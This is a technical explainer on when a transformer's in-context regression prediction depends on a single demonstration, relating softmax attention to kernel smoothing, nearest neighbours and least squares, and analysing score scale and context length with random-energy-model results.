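# When a Transformer's In-Context Prediction Depends on a Single Example, and What This Says About Implicit Regression

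## In-context regression and how attention weighs examples

In in-context learning, a model uses examples in its prompt to improve its predictions, while its weights (its trained parameters) stay fixed. For example, if a prompt pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", then ends with "chien", a capable language model continues with "dog". Each input paired with its label is called a demonstration, and the last input, whose label the model has to supply, is called the query.

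A transformer, the neural network architecture behind today's large language models, turns a prompt into a sequence of vectors and passes them through a stack of layers. One run from prompt to prediction is called a forward pass. The parameters do not change, so anything the model learns from the demonstrations must be learned during that pass. A common interpretation is that the layers perform a regression, fitting a function to all the demonstrations and evaluating it at the query. But attention, the operation that carries information from the demonstrations to the query, can put nearly all its weight on one demonstration, and the prediction is then close to a copy of that demonstration's label. Both possibilities are easy to follow in small regression problems, which use numbers in place of words.

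### The standard experiment

Text is an awkward place to study the question, because nobody can write down the function that links "chien" to "dog" or rule out that the model stored the answer in training. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, therefore used prompts of the form

$$(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_n, y_n, x),$$

where each input $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, each label is $y_i = f(x_i)$, and $x$ is the query. They drew a new function $f$ and new inputs at random for every prompt. In the basic version $f$ is linear, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, with $d = 20$, and both the inputs and the coefficient vector $w$ come from a standard Gaussian distribution.

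Their model was a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters, trained from scratch on these prompts and not on text. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each and minimized the squared error of the predicted labels. This error included every position in the prompt, so the model had to predict $y_1$ from $x_1$ alone, $y_2$ from the first pair and $x_2$, and so on. As a result, one trained model handles both short and long prompts.

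Using a new function $f$ in each prompt makes this a test of in-context learning, because if $f$ were always the same, a model could store it in its parameters and ignore the demonstrations. Garg and colleagues' model got an error below 0.001 with 40 demonstrations, which is too low to be explained by looking up one of the roughly 32 million coefficient vectors covered in training. They calculated that even the best match among those vectors would leave an expected error of about 0.2 on a new prompt.

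Like any learning algorithm, such a model takes a dataset and a new input and returns a prediction for that input. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that ordinary least squares is, by this definition, an in-context learner for linear functions. The transformer differs in that its procedure results from training rather than from a statistician's design.

### Scores, softmax and attention weights

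Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave attention its present form. A layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices to obtain three new vectors, called the query vector, the key and the value. To update the last position, where the new input stands, the head takes that position's query vector $q$ and compares it with the key $k_i$ of each position $i$. The result is the score

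$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key as a list of numbers. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, and the head's output is the average of the values $v_i$ under those weights:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i .$$

Attention weights are positive and add up to one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares the operation to a database query and describes two special cases. If one weight equals 1 and the others 0, the head returns a single stored record. If all weights are equal, it returns the mean of everything stored.

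If the components of $q$ and $k_i$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so the dot products spread more widely as $d_k$ grows. Vaswani and colleagues added the divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small, which hampers training.

For regression prompts the whole thing reduces to one line. Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, analyse a single head in which each demonstration occupies one position, the keys and query vectors depend only on the inputs, and the values are the labels. The head's prediction is then

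$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^n a_i\, y_i, \qquad s_i = x_i^\top M x,$$

with one matrix $M$ that combines the key and query matrices and absorbs the divisor. Garg's prompts put $x_i$ and $y_i$ at separate positions, so there an earlier layer has to bring them together first. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, report evidence that trained transformers do something of this kind.

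### A worked example

In this example, each input has two components and the function is $f(u, v) = 10u + 5v$. The query is $(1, 0)$, so the correct label is 10. The matrix $M$ is the identity, so each score is the dot product of the demonstration's input with the query.

| Demonstration | Label | Score | Attention weight | Score × 5 | New attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 11 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 4 | 0.982 |
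| (0, 1) | 5 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.018 |
| (−1, 0) | −10 | −1 | 0.10 | −5 | 0.0001 |

With the original scores, the exponentials are 2.23, 1 and 0.37, which sum to 3.59. Dividing each by the sum gives the weights in the fourth column. All three labels contribute to the prediction, which is 7.18. Multiplying the scores by five changes the exponentials to 54.6, 1 and 0.007. The first demonstration then receives 98 per cent of the weight, and the prediction becomes 10.89, close to that demonstration's label of 11.

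The order of the demonstrations has not changed, and neither have the inputs or the labels. What has changed is the differences between scores, and the softmax depends on nothing else, since the ratio of two attention weights is

$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} = e^{\,s_i - s_j}.$$

A score difference of 0.8 gives the first demonstration 2.2 times the weight of the second, and a difference of 4 gives it 55 times. If we write the scores as $\beta s_i$, the multiplier $\beta$ is called the inverse temperature, a name from statistical physics. At $\beta = 0$ all demonstrations have equal weight, and as $\beta$ grows the weight of the one with the highest score approaches 1 (barring ties). No one sets $\beta$ by hand in a trained transformer, but larger entries in $M$ or longer input vectors have the same effect as a larger $\beta$ because they increase the spread of the scores, which is called the score scale.

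### Four classical predictors in one form

Statistics has several standard ways to predict a label from $n$ examples, and four of them are enough to place attention among its relatives. The plain average ignores the query altogether:

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i .$$

Kernel smoothing, which Nadaraya and Watson introduced independently in 1964, averages the labels with more weight on inputs close to the query. With the common Gaussian kernel the formula is

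$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i K_i\, y_i}{\sum_j K_j}, \qquad K_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where the bandwidth $h$ fixes how quickly the weight falls off with distance.

The kernel weights reduce to softmax attention weights when all the $x_i$ have the same length. Multiplying out the squared distance gives $\lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert x_i\rVert^2 - 2\,x \cdot x_i$. The first two terms are then the same for every demonstration and cancel in the ratio, which leaves a softmax over dot products with $\beta = 1/h^2$. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) describes the bandwidth as the square root of the softmax temperature. In the worked example every input has length 1, so multiplying the scores by five is equivalent to narrowing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.45.

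If the vectors differ in length, a single head no longer matches the Gaussian formula exactly. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025) make this point about keys and queries in *Test-time regression*, and suggest it as a reason why normalising both helps in large models. A deeper network can avoid the restriction. In *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) construct a transformer whose earlier layers compute the squared distances, so that a softmax in the last layer reproduces the Gaussian formula exactly. Another difference, which *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) stresses, is that kernel smoothing measures similarity by geometric distance, while attention learns a measure from data through the matrix $M$.

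The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest input:

$$\hat y = y_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \lVert x - x_i \rVert .$$

A more general version averages the labels of the $k$ closest inputs. As *A Joint introduction to Gaussian Processes and Relevance Vector Machines* (2020) notes, setting $k = 1$ copies the closest input's label, and setting $k = n$ averages all the labels.

Least squares works differently, since it first fits a coefficient vector to all the demonstrations. It chooses the $w$ that minimises the sum of the squared errors $(w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$ and then predicts $w \cdot x$. If $X$ is the matrix with the inputs as rows and $y$ the list of labels, the prediction is

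$$\hat y = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

(With fewer demonstrations than dimensions many vectors fit perfectly, and the usual convention is to take the shortest.) Gradient descent approaches the same answer gradually. It starts from $w = 0$ and repeatedly moves $w$ a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For the loss $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$ and a step size $\eta$, the prediction after one step is

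$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_i (x_i \cdot x)\, y_i .$$

All these formulas have the shape

$$\hat y = \sum_i c_i\, y_i ,$$

a weighted sum of the labels in which the weights $c_i$ depend on the query and the inputs. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, call methods of this shape smoothers. They add that for kernel smoothing, nearest neighbours and least squares the weights do not depend on the labels themselves. The same holds for the single attention head above, because its scores come from the inputs alone. For least squares the shape is less obvious than for the others, but $c_i$ is simply the $i$-th entry of $x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top$. Applied to the worked example, the predictors compare as follows.

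| Predictor | Weight on label 11 | Weight on label 5 | Weight on label −10 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Kernel smoothing, $h = 1$ (softmax, original scores) | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 7.18 |
| Kernel smoothing, $h = 0.45$ (softmax, scores × 5) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 10.89 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11.00 |
| One gradient step, $\eta = 1$ | 0.27 | 0 | −0.33 | 6.27 |
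| Least squares | 0.40 | −0.24 | −0.68 | 10.00 |

Least squares predicts the label exactly, as it must when the function is linear, the labels carry no noise and the demonstrations span both dimensions. Its largest weight in absolute size falls on the demonstration farthest from the query. That demonstration's input, $(-1, 0)$, points directly away from the query, $(1, 0)$, so under a linear function its label of −10 is strong evidence for +10, and least squares gives it a negative weight. Goulet Coulombe (2025), in *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism*, observes that no nearest-neighbour rule can use an opposite example like this. A single softmax average of the labels cannot do so either, because its weights are positive and sum to one, so its prediction always lies between the smallest and largest labels in the prompt.

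The gradient step can, because it uses the dot products directly, without a softmax. Multiplying every dot product by five multiplies its prediction by five and leaves the proportions between the weights unchanged. Collins and colleagues note the same of linear attention, which omits the softmax. A change of scale alone can therefore concentrate the weight on one demonstration only when there is a softmax.

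### The implicit-regression hypothesis

The implicit-regression hypothesis holds that a transformer's forward pass carries out a regression method, such as gradient descent or least squares, on the demonstrations in the prompt. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proposed it for standard learning algorithms in general in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, and von Oswald and colleagues proposed it for gradient descent. Both groups gave evidence from transformers trained on linear problems.

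A prediction that depends on one label seems hard to reconcile with regression. In 20 dimensions, a single demonstration fixes one of the 20 numbers needed to specify a linear function, and a regression method is accurate because it combines many demonstrations. In the worked example, changing the label −10 to −9 lowers the least-squares prediction from 10 to 9.32 but moves the softmax prediction with the larger scores by about 0.0001.

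The conflict is strongest if "regression" means fitting coefficients. Wang and colleagues use the word more broadly, counting softmax attention as a regression method because it is a kernel smoother when the vectors have equal length. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) adopts the same classification. Under this definition, copying the nearest example's label is also regression, because it is kernel smoothing with a very narrow bandwidth.

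## What it means for one example to dominate a prediction

In the worked example with the larger scores, "concentrated attention", "dependence on one label" and "copying" all describe the same event. In a trained transformer with many heads and layers, any one of these can occur without the others, so each needs its own measure.

### Measures of attention and measures of the prediction

The largest attention weight, $a_{\max}$, is the simplest measure, but it ignores where the rest of the weight goes. If $a_{\max} = 0.5$, the other half may sit on a single demonstration or on a hundred. The effective number of examples distinguishes these cases:

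$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

The effective number of demonstrations equals $n$ when all $n$ weights are equal and 1 when one demonstration has all the weight. If one demonstration has half the weight, the effective number is 2 when a second demonstration has the other half and about 4 when a hundred others share it equally. It lies between $1/a_{\max}$ and $1/a_{\max}^2$, where $a_{\max}$ is the largest weight, so a largest weight of 0.9 means an effective number between 1.11 and 1.23. Naim, Bolte and Asher call this quantity the effective context size in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*.

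Both of these describe attention. Label influence describes the prediction:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial y_i},$$

the change in the prediction per unit of change in one label, with the rest of the prompt fixed. For the single head of the previous section $g_i$ is simply $a_i$, and for least squares it is the coefficient $c_i$. Influences can be negative and need not sum to one, so comparing demonstrations requires absolute values:

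$$\pi_i = \frac{|g_i|}{\sum_j |g_j|}.$$

A prediction shows single-example dominance when one demonstration has a share $\pi_i$ close to 1. This report uses a cut-off of 0.9, though any cut-off is a convention. If the prediction hardly responds to any label, the denominator is close to zero and the shares are meaningless. In the worked example, the first demonstration has a share of 0.98 under the softmax with larger scores. Under least squares, the demonstration that points away from the query has the largest share, 0.52.

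The last measure is the distance $|\hat y - y_i|$ between the output and a stored label. A small distance can be a coincidence. For example, three equally weighted labels of 4, 5 and 6 give a prediction of exactly 5, although the demonstration labeled 5 has only a third of the influence.

Alemanno (2026), in *Attention over noisy examples*, also treats the attention weights and the output separately, in a model where attention returns a vector rather than a label. The model stores noisy copies of hidden binary patterns and applies one softmax step to a fresh noisy copy. Alemanno measured the effective number of stored copies that shared the weight and the overlap between the output and the nearest stored copy. At the inverse temperature where the theory predicts that the weights collapse onto a few copies, the effective number was still three to six. The output reproduced a single stored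 copy only at about 2.3 times that inverse temperature.

### How large a lead guarantees the weight

For a single head, the scores alone are enough to guarantee concentration. Let the top score $s_1$ exceed every other score by at least $D$. Dividing the numerator and denominator of its softmax weight by $e^{s_1}$ gives

$$a_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} e^{-(s_1 - s_j)}}.$$

Each of the $n-1$ terms in the sum is at most $e^{-D}$, and therefore

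$$a_1 \ge \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-D}}.$$

Naim and colleagues state this bound for a head at the query position. Solving it for $D$ shows that a lead of $\ln\!\big((n-1)\,p/(1-p)\big)$ guarantees a weight of at least $p$.

| Demonstrations | Lead for half the weight | Lead for 90 per cent | Lead for 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 101 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 10,001 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 13.8 |

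The guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the other scores are exactly $D$ below the top. If most of them are much lower, a smaller lead is enough. When the score gap (the top score minus the second) is exactly $D$, the top weight cannot exceed $1/(1+e^{-D})$, so 90 per cent of the weight requires a gap of at least 2.2 in a prompt of any length. The worked example with larger scores has a gap of 4, which puts the top weight between 0.965 and 0.982. It is near the upper end because the third demonstration's score is so low.

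When the values are the labels themselves, the bound extends to the output:

$$|\hat y - y_1| \le (1 - a_1)\,\max_j |y_j - y_1| .$$

In the worked example, the right-hand side is 0.38 and the actual distance is 0.11. The second factor matters when labels differ greatly in size. Suppose one demonstration has label 1 and weight 0.99, and another has label 1,000 and weight 0.01. The prediction is then 10.99, which is 9.99 away from the first demonstration's label even though that demonstration dominates by label influence.

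A softmax over several finite scores never gives any of them a weight of exactly 1, so it can only copy an example approximately. Research on Hopfield networks, which store patterns and return the one that best matches an input, has quantified this error. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) proves that the error in retrieving a stored pattern falls exponentially as that pattern's separation from the others grows. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) replaces the softmax with functions that can set small weights to zero. This makes retrieval exact once the separation exceeds a finite margin.

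### Cases where the measures disagree

Suppose a prompt contains the same demonstration twice and nothing else resembles the query. The two scores tie, each copy gets half the weight, and the effective number of examples is 2. The output matches their shared label almost exactly, but neither copy dominates. If the two demonstrations have the same input but different labels, say 4 and 10, the head returns 7, which matches neither. It is reasonable to add up the influence of exact duplicates and treat them as one example, as long as the grouping is reported.

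Near-duplicates are harder to group. Alemanno applied the softmax step to fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, with 256 stored examples per class. Many stored pictures were almost equally close to a given test picture, so the gap between the two best matches was a third of what independent Gaussian scores would produce. Even when the scores within a class had a standard deviation of 10, about six examples shared the weight, whereas the Gaussian theory predicts 1.5.

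Duplicates also show why removing a demonstration is a different test from changing its label. Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, define influence by removal, as the change in the loss on the query when one demonstration leaves the prompt. For a single head, with $\hat y_{-i}$ as the prediction from the remaining demonstrations,

$$\hat y - \hat y_{-i} = a_i\,(y_i - \hat y_{-i}) .$$

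Removing one of two identical demonstrations changes almost nothing, because the other takes over its weight. Removing a demonstration that holds 98 per cent of the weight also changes almost nothing if the others would have predicted its label anyway. A removal test measures whether the remaining demonstrations would give a similar prediction, so the effect can be small even when the original prediction depends completely on the removed demonstration's label.

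Classification raises a similar problem. Suppose ten neighbours of the query each have a tenth of the weight and all are labelled "cat". Averaging their labels gives "cat" with full confidence, and so does copying the nearest neighbour's label, so we can't tell from the output which one the model did. We can tell by relabelling the nearest neighbour, because the answer changes if the model is copying but stays "cat", with 0.9 of the vote, if it is averaging.

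This ambiguity affects the evidence from real models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that take the labelled rows of a table as demonstrations and predict the label of a new row. One of them, TabPFNv2, has a late layer whose attention falls mostly on rows of a single class. Across 49 classification datasets, a vote weighted by that layer's attention had a mean correlation of 0.89 with the model's class probabilities.

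Biloš and colleagues also report a mean largest weight of 0.925 in this layer, which would suggest copying, but this cannot be the weight that a typical query gives its top row. The mean entropy they report for the layer is 1.756, which corresponds (with natural logarithms) to an even spread over about six rows. A weight of 0.925 on one row would allow an entropy of at most about 0.8, even with the rest spread over 1,600 other rows. In the regression version of the model, where copying and averaging do produce different outputs, the largest weight was only about 0.26.

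Attention can also fall on a position that holds no label. In the prompts of Garg and colleagues, $x_i$ and $y_i$ occupy separate positions, so a first-layer head that puts all its weight on $x_i$ transfers an input but no label. von Oswald and colleagues join each input and its label in one vector, so a weight on a position is a weight on a whole demonstration. Naim and colleagues keep them separate, and their effective context size counts positions rather than demonstrations.

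Counting only the label positions does not solve the problem in deeper layers. In Mitra, another of the tabular models that Biloš and colleagues examined, every row has a separate slot for its label. A vote based on attention to the label slots alone reached about 0.74 accuracy at best, compared with about 0.81 when the vote used all slots. Biloš and colleagues attribute the difference to attention between the columns, which mixes label information into the other slots.

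With several heads, the prediction depends on how the network combines them. If it adds the head outputs with coefficients $b_h$, the influence of label $i$ is

$$g_i = \sum_h b_h\, a_i^{(h)} .$$

Suppose a layer has eight heads, each with a coefficient of 1/8, and the prompt contains 100 demonstrations. If one head puts all its weight on a single demonstration and the other seven spread theirs evenly, the largest weight in the layer is 1, but that demonstration's label influence is only 0.13. Averaging the effective number over heads can mislead in the same way. If each head puts all its weight on a different demonstration, the average effective number is 1, but the prediction depends equally on eight labels.

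A head's vote can even be negatively correlated with the model's predictions. On one medical dataset, Biloš and colleagues found that one head's vote in TabPFNv2's late layer had a correlation of 0.98 with the predictions, while another's had a correlation of −0.62. Across ten datasets, disabling whichever head in that layer mattered most lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points.

Depth causes the most serious disagreement between effective number and influence. Suppose an early layer writes the average of all $n$ labels into position 7, and the last layer puts all its attention on position 7. The last layer has an effective number of 1, but every label has an influence of $1/n$. Conversely, if an early layer copies one label into every position, the last layer can attend to all positions equally while the prediction depends on that label alone.

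When the scores do not depend on the labels, multiplying the attention weights along each path through the layers and adding up the paths gives the correct influence. In deeper layers the scores usually do depend on them, because earlier layers have already mixed labels into the keys and query vectors. Even for a head whose values are still the raw labels, the influence then becomes

$$g_i = a_i + \sum_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial y_i}\, y_j .$$

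The second term measures how a change in one label redirects attention among all the demonstrations, and no map of the weights contains it.

Removing a row has a similar indirect effect, because the model re-encodes all the remaining rows without it. Benihaddadene and colleagues found that, with 4,096 demonstrations, these changes were about 0.5 per cent of the size of the representations, so they ignore the changes and fit a linear model to the representations from a single forward pass. The resulting influence scores had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.67 with the effects of actually removing rows in two tabular models. These correlations are high enough for finding mislabelled rows, but they do not establish that a particular row dominates a particular prediction.

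### Least squares with one distant example

One label can also carry a large weight when there is no attention at all. Consider a regression line through the origin, $f(x) = wx$, with nine demonstrations at $x = 1$ and one at $x = 10$. The least-squares formula reduces to

$$\hat y = x\,\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}, \qquad \sum_i x_i^2 = 9 \cdot 1^2 + 10^2 = 109 .$$

For a query at 10, the coefficient of the distant example's label is $10 \cdot 10/109 = 100/109$, or about 0.92. Each of the nine near labels has a coefficient of $10 \cdot 1/109$, or about 0.09.

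Now let the true slope be 2, so that the near labels are all 2 and the distant label should be 20, and suppose someone recorded it as 30. The fitted slope is $(9 \cdot 2 + 10 \cdot 30)/109 = 2.92$ and the prediction at 10 is 29.2. Ordinary regression has nearly copied a wrong label, although nine other demonstrations contradict it. The prediction can be rewritten as

$$\hat y = \tfrac{100}{109}\, y_{\text{far}} + \tfrac{9}{109}\, \hat y_{\text{near}},$$

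where $\hat y_{\text{near}}$ is the value at 10 that the nine near examples alone would give, here 20. Statisticians call the first coefficient the leverage of the distant example. It is large for a good reason. An error of 1 in a label at $x = 10$ shifts that example's estimate of the slope by 0.1, and the same error at $x = 1$ shifts it by 1. If all labels are equally noisy, the distant example therefore deserves 100 times the weight of a near one in estimating the slope.

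The distant label's coefficient of 0.92 is larger than its share of the label influence, because the coefficients sum to more than one. The nine near labels together have a coefficient of 90/109, so raising all nine by 1 moves the prediction by 0.83. The distant label's share is therefore $100/190$, or 0.53, which falls short of dominance as defined above. Moving the distant example far enough out would raise its share to meet that definition.

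| Distant input | Query | Coefficient of distant label | Coefficient of each near label | Distant label's share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.92 |

When the distant input is at 100 and the query is close to it, least squares meets the 0.9 criterion and copies the distant example's label almost exactly. If the query is at 1 instead, the label is just as dominant, but the prediction is only about a hundredth of it. So even in ordinary regression, an example can dominate a prediction without its label being copied, and neither dominance nor copying rules out regression.

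A ridge penalty adds a constant to the 109 in the denominator, so the effect weakens only slowly as the penalty grows. A penalty of 10, which Benihaddadene and colleagues use in their linear model, would lower the coefficient from 0.92 to 0.84.

### What an attention map can establish

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| One head concentrates on one position | That head's largest weight or effective number |
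| One demonstration dominates the prediction | The influence of every label on the final output |
| The model copies a label | The output stays close to the label as the label changes |
| The prediction needs a given attention pattern | The effect of altering that pattern |

An attention map directly supports only the first claim. Researchers debated the others well before in-context regression became a research topic. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights in text models were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*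 (2022) notes that setting the highest weight to zero often did not change the decisions of Serrano and Smith's classifiers.

One reply to this criticism, "Attention is not not Explanation", found that the substitute weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022). In another, *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal case against attention as explanation is mistaken, and that a suitably isolated part of attention does have a causal role in the output.

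Results from the tabular models support a position between the two. When Biloš and colleagues replaced the attention weights in TabPFNv2's late layer with equal ones, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always guessing the most common class. The model's accuracy therefore depends on that attention pattern. But disabling the feed-forward part of any single layer reduced accuracy at least as much, and equalizing all the weights at once cannot show that one row mattered more than the rest.

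Showing that one example dominates a prediction requires measuring how the output changes with each example's label. If the labels are numbers, one backward pass gives the derivatives of the prediction with respect to all of them. These derivatives describe only small changes, so a claim that the model copies a label also requires testing larger ones. The prediction should change one for one with the suspected label across a range of values, and stay the same when the other labels change. Labels that are words can't be changed by small amounts, so the nearest equivalent is to swap each label in turn for a different one.

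## How context length and score scale decide whether one example wins

In a prompt of about a hundred demonstrations, a demonstration whose score exceeds every other by 6.8 is guaranteed 90 per cent of the attention weight. How often such a lead occurs depends on the number of demonstrations and the score scale. For random scores, this frequency can be derived from the random energy model, which the physicist Bernard Derrida introduced in 1980 to describe disordered magnets.

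### The freezing threshold for random scores

Suppose the $n$ scores are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $s$. The mean does not matter, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A single head that scores Garg and colleagues' prompts by $s_i = x_i^\top M x$ satisfies this assumption exactly. The inputs are independent Gaussian vectors, so for a fixed query $x$ the scores are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviation $s = \|Mx\|$.

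The random energy model has $2^N$ states with independent Gaussian energies $E$, and the system occupies each state with a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$. If demonstrations take the place of states, and scores the place of $-\beta E$, these probabilities are the attention weights. Derrida and Mottishaw (2024), in *Generalizations of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking and overlaps in random energy models*, put the model's phase transition at $\beta = 2\sqrt{\ln 2}$ for energies of variance $N/2$. With $n = 2^N$, this becomes a threshold for the score scale:

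$$s_c = \sqrt{2 \ln n}.$$

The threshold follows from counting scores. The number of scores near $us$, which is $u$ standard deviations above the mean, is roughly $n e^{-u^2/2}$ if we leave out slowly varying factors. Each of them adds $e^{us}$ to the denominator of the softmax, so together they add about

$$n\, e^{\,us - u^2/2}.$$

This total is largest at $u = s$, so the denominator comes mainly from scores about $s$ standard deviations above the mean, if the prompt contains any. The expected number of such scores is about $n e^{-s^2/2}$, which drops below 1 when $s$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

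Below the threshold, many fairly high scores together contribute more to the softmax denominator than the single highest score does. Above it, such a group would need scores higher than any in the prompt, so the few highest scores supply most of the denominator. Physicists call this change freezing.

| Demonstrations | Threshold for $s$ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 |
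| 1,000,000 | 5.3 |

The threshold score scale rises slowly with context length, and is only 1.7 times as large for a million demonstrations as for a hundred. Well below the threshold, attention is spread over many examples. Malatesta (2025), in *The Random Energy Model*, computes the sum of squared weights above and below the threshold. When the score scale $s$ is less than half the threshold, his result corresponds to an effective number of examples of about $n e^{-s^2}$. At $s = 1$, that is 37 per cent of the demonstrations, or about 3,700 out of 10,000.

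### How many examples share the weight above the threshold

Just above the threshold, several demonstrations still share the weight. Near the top of the list, the number of Gaussian scores at a distance $x$ below the edge grows in proportion to $e^{\mu x}$, where $\mu = s_c/s$. Malatesta turns this into a distribution of weights. A demonstration has weight $w$ when the ratio of its own term in the denominator to the sum of all the other terms is $w/(1-w)$. Substituting this into the exponential law gives the expected number of demonstrations per unit of weight,

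$$f(w) = \frac{\sin \pi\mu}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{w(1-w)}\left(\frac{1-w}{w}\right)^{\mu},$$

where the factor $\sin(\pi\mu)/\pi$ makes the weights sum to one. Integrating $w^2 f(w)$ then gives the expected sum of squared weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i a_i^2 = 1 - \frac{s_c}{s}.$$

With 10,000 demonstrations and a score scale of 4.7, about 10 per cent above the threshold, the expected sum is 0.09. Alemanno points out that the average effective number of examples is at least the reciprocal of this sum, so here it is at least 11.

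The same function $f$ shows how often one example dominates. At most one weight can exceed one half, so above that value $f$ is also the distribution of the largest weight, as Monthus and Garel, in *On the critical weight statistics of the Random Energy Model*, use it. Integrating it from $p$ to 1 gives, for $p \ge 1/2$,

$$P(a_{\max} > p) = \frac{\sin \pi\mu}{\pi\mu}\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{\mu}.$$

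| $s$ divided by threshold | Expected sum of squared weights | Prompts with a top weight above 0.5 | Prompts with a top weight above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 23% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 64% | 21% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 90% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 98% | 79% |

For a single head whose values are the labels, an example's attention weight equals its label's influence on the prediction, so the last column gives the share of prompts in which one example dominates. That share reaches half only when the score scale is about four times the freezing threshold, or about 12 for a hundred demonstrations, so freezing is a much weaker condition than dominance.

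The figures also vary widely between prompts with the same $n$ and $s$. At twice the threshold, the sum of squared weights has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, calculated from Derrida and Mottishaw's moments. This variation does not shrink as the prompt gets longer, because a few top scores determine the sum however many others there are.

All these formulas describe the limit of very large $n$, where the expected sum of squared weights is zero at the threshold. At realistic lengths the change is gradual. Monthus and Garel found that the expected sum at the threshold falls only as $1/\sqrt{\log_2 n}$, and their simulations with up to about a million states match this rate. Going from a thousand demonstrations to a million would reduce it by a factor of 1.4. Most of the expected sum comes from a minority of cases in which one weight is very large.

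### Keys on a sphere

In many transformers, normalisation gives the vectors a fixed length, so the keys lie on a sphere and the score has a maximum, unlike a Gaussian score. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a fixed query direction $q$ and $n$ keys $x_i$ drawn independently on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, with scores $\beta\, q \cdot x_i$. It holds $d$ fixed and examines how fast $\beta$ has to grow with $n$ for attention to remain selective.

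Their argument counts the keys in a window around the query. Let $T_i = 1 - q \cdot x_i$, which is half the squared distance from key $i$ to the query. The weight of a key is proportional to $e^{-\beta T_i}$, so a key counts only if its $T_i$ is within roughly $1/\beta$ of the smallest one. That corresponds to a patch around the query with a radius of about $\beta^{-1/2}$. The surface of the sphere has $d-1$ dimensions, so the expected number of keys in the patch is proportional to

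$$n\,\beta^{-(d-1)/2}.$$

Setting this number to 1 gives the critical inverse temperature, up to a constant:

$$\beta_c \propto n^{2/(d-1)}.$$

| Growth of $\beta$ | Keys in the window | Attention weights for long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than $n^{2/(d-1)}$ | More and more | Every single weight tends to 0 |
| In proportion to $n^{2/(d-1)}$ | A few, varying by prompt | A few nearest keys share the weight |
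| Faster than $n^{2/(d-1)}$ | None besides the nearest | The nearest key's weight tends to 1 |

In kernel smoothing terms, the head has a bandwidth $h$ given by $\beta = 1/h^2$. As the number of keys $n$ grows, the critical bandwidth shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(d-1)}$, and so does the distance from the query to its nearest key. The head therefore copies the label of the nearest key when its bandwidth is much narrower than that distance, and averages the labels in a neighbourhood when its bandwidth is wider.

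Bruno and colleagues checked the prediction by simulation with $d = 5$, where $\beta_c$ grows as $\sqrt n$. They averaged the largest weight over 100 random contexts for each combination of $n$ and $\beta$. This average was small below the predicted line and approached 1 above it.

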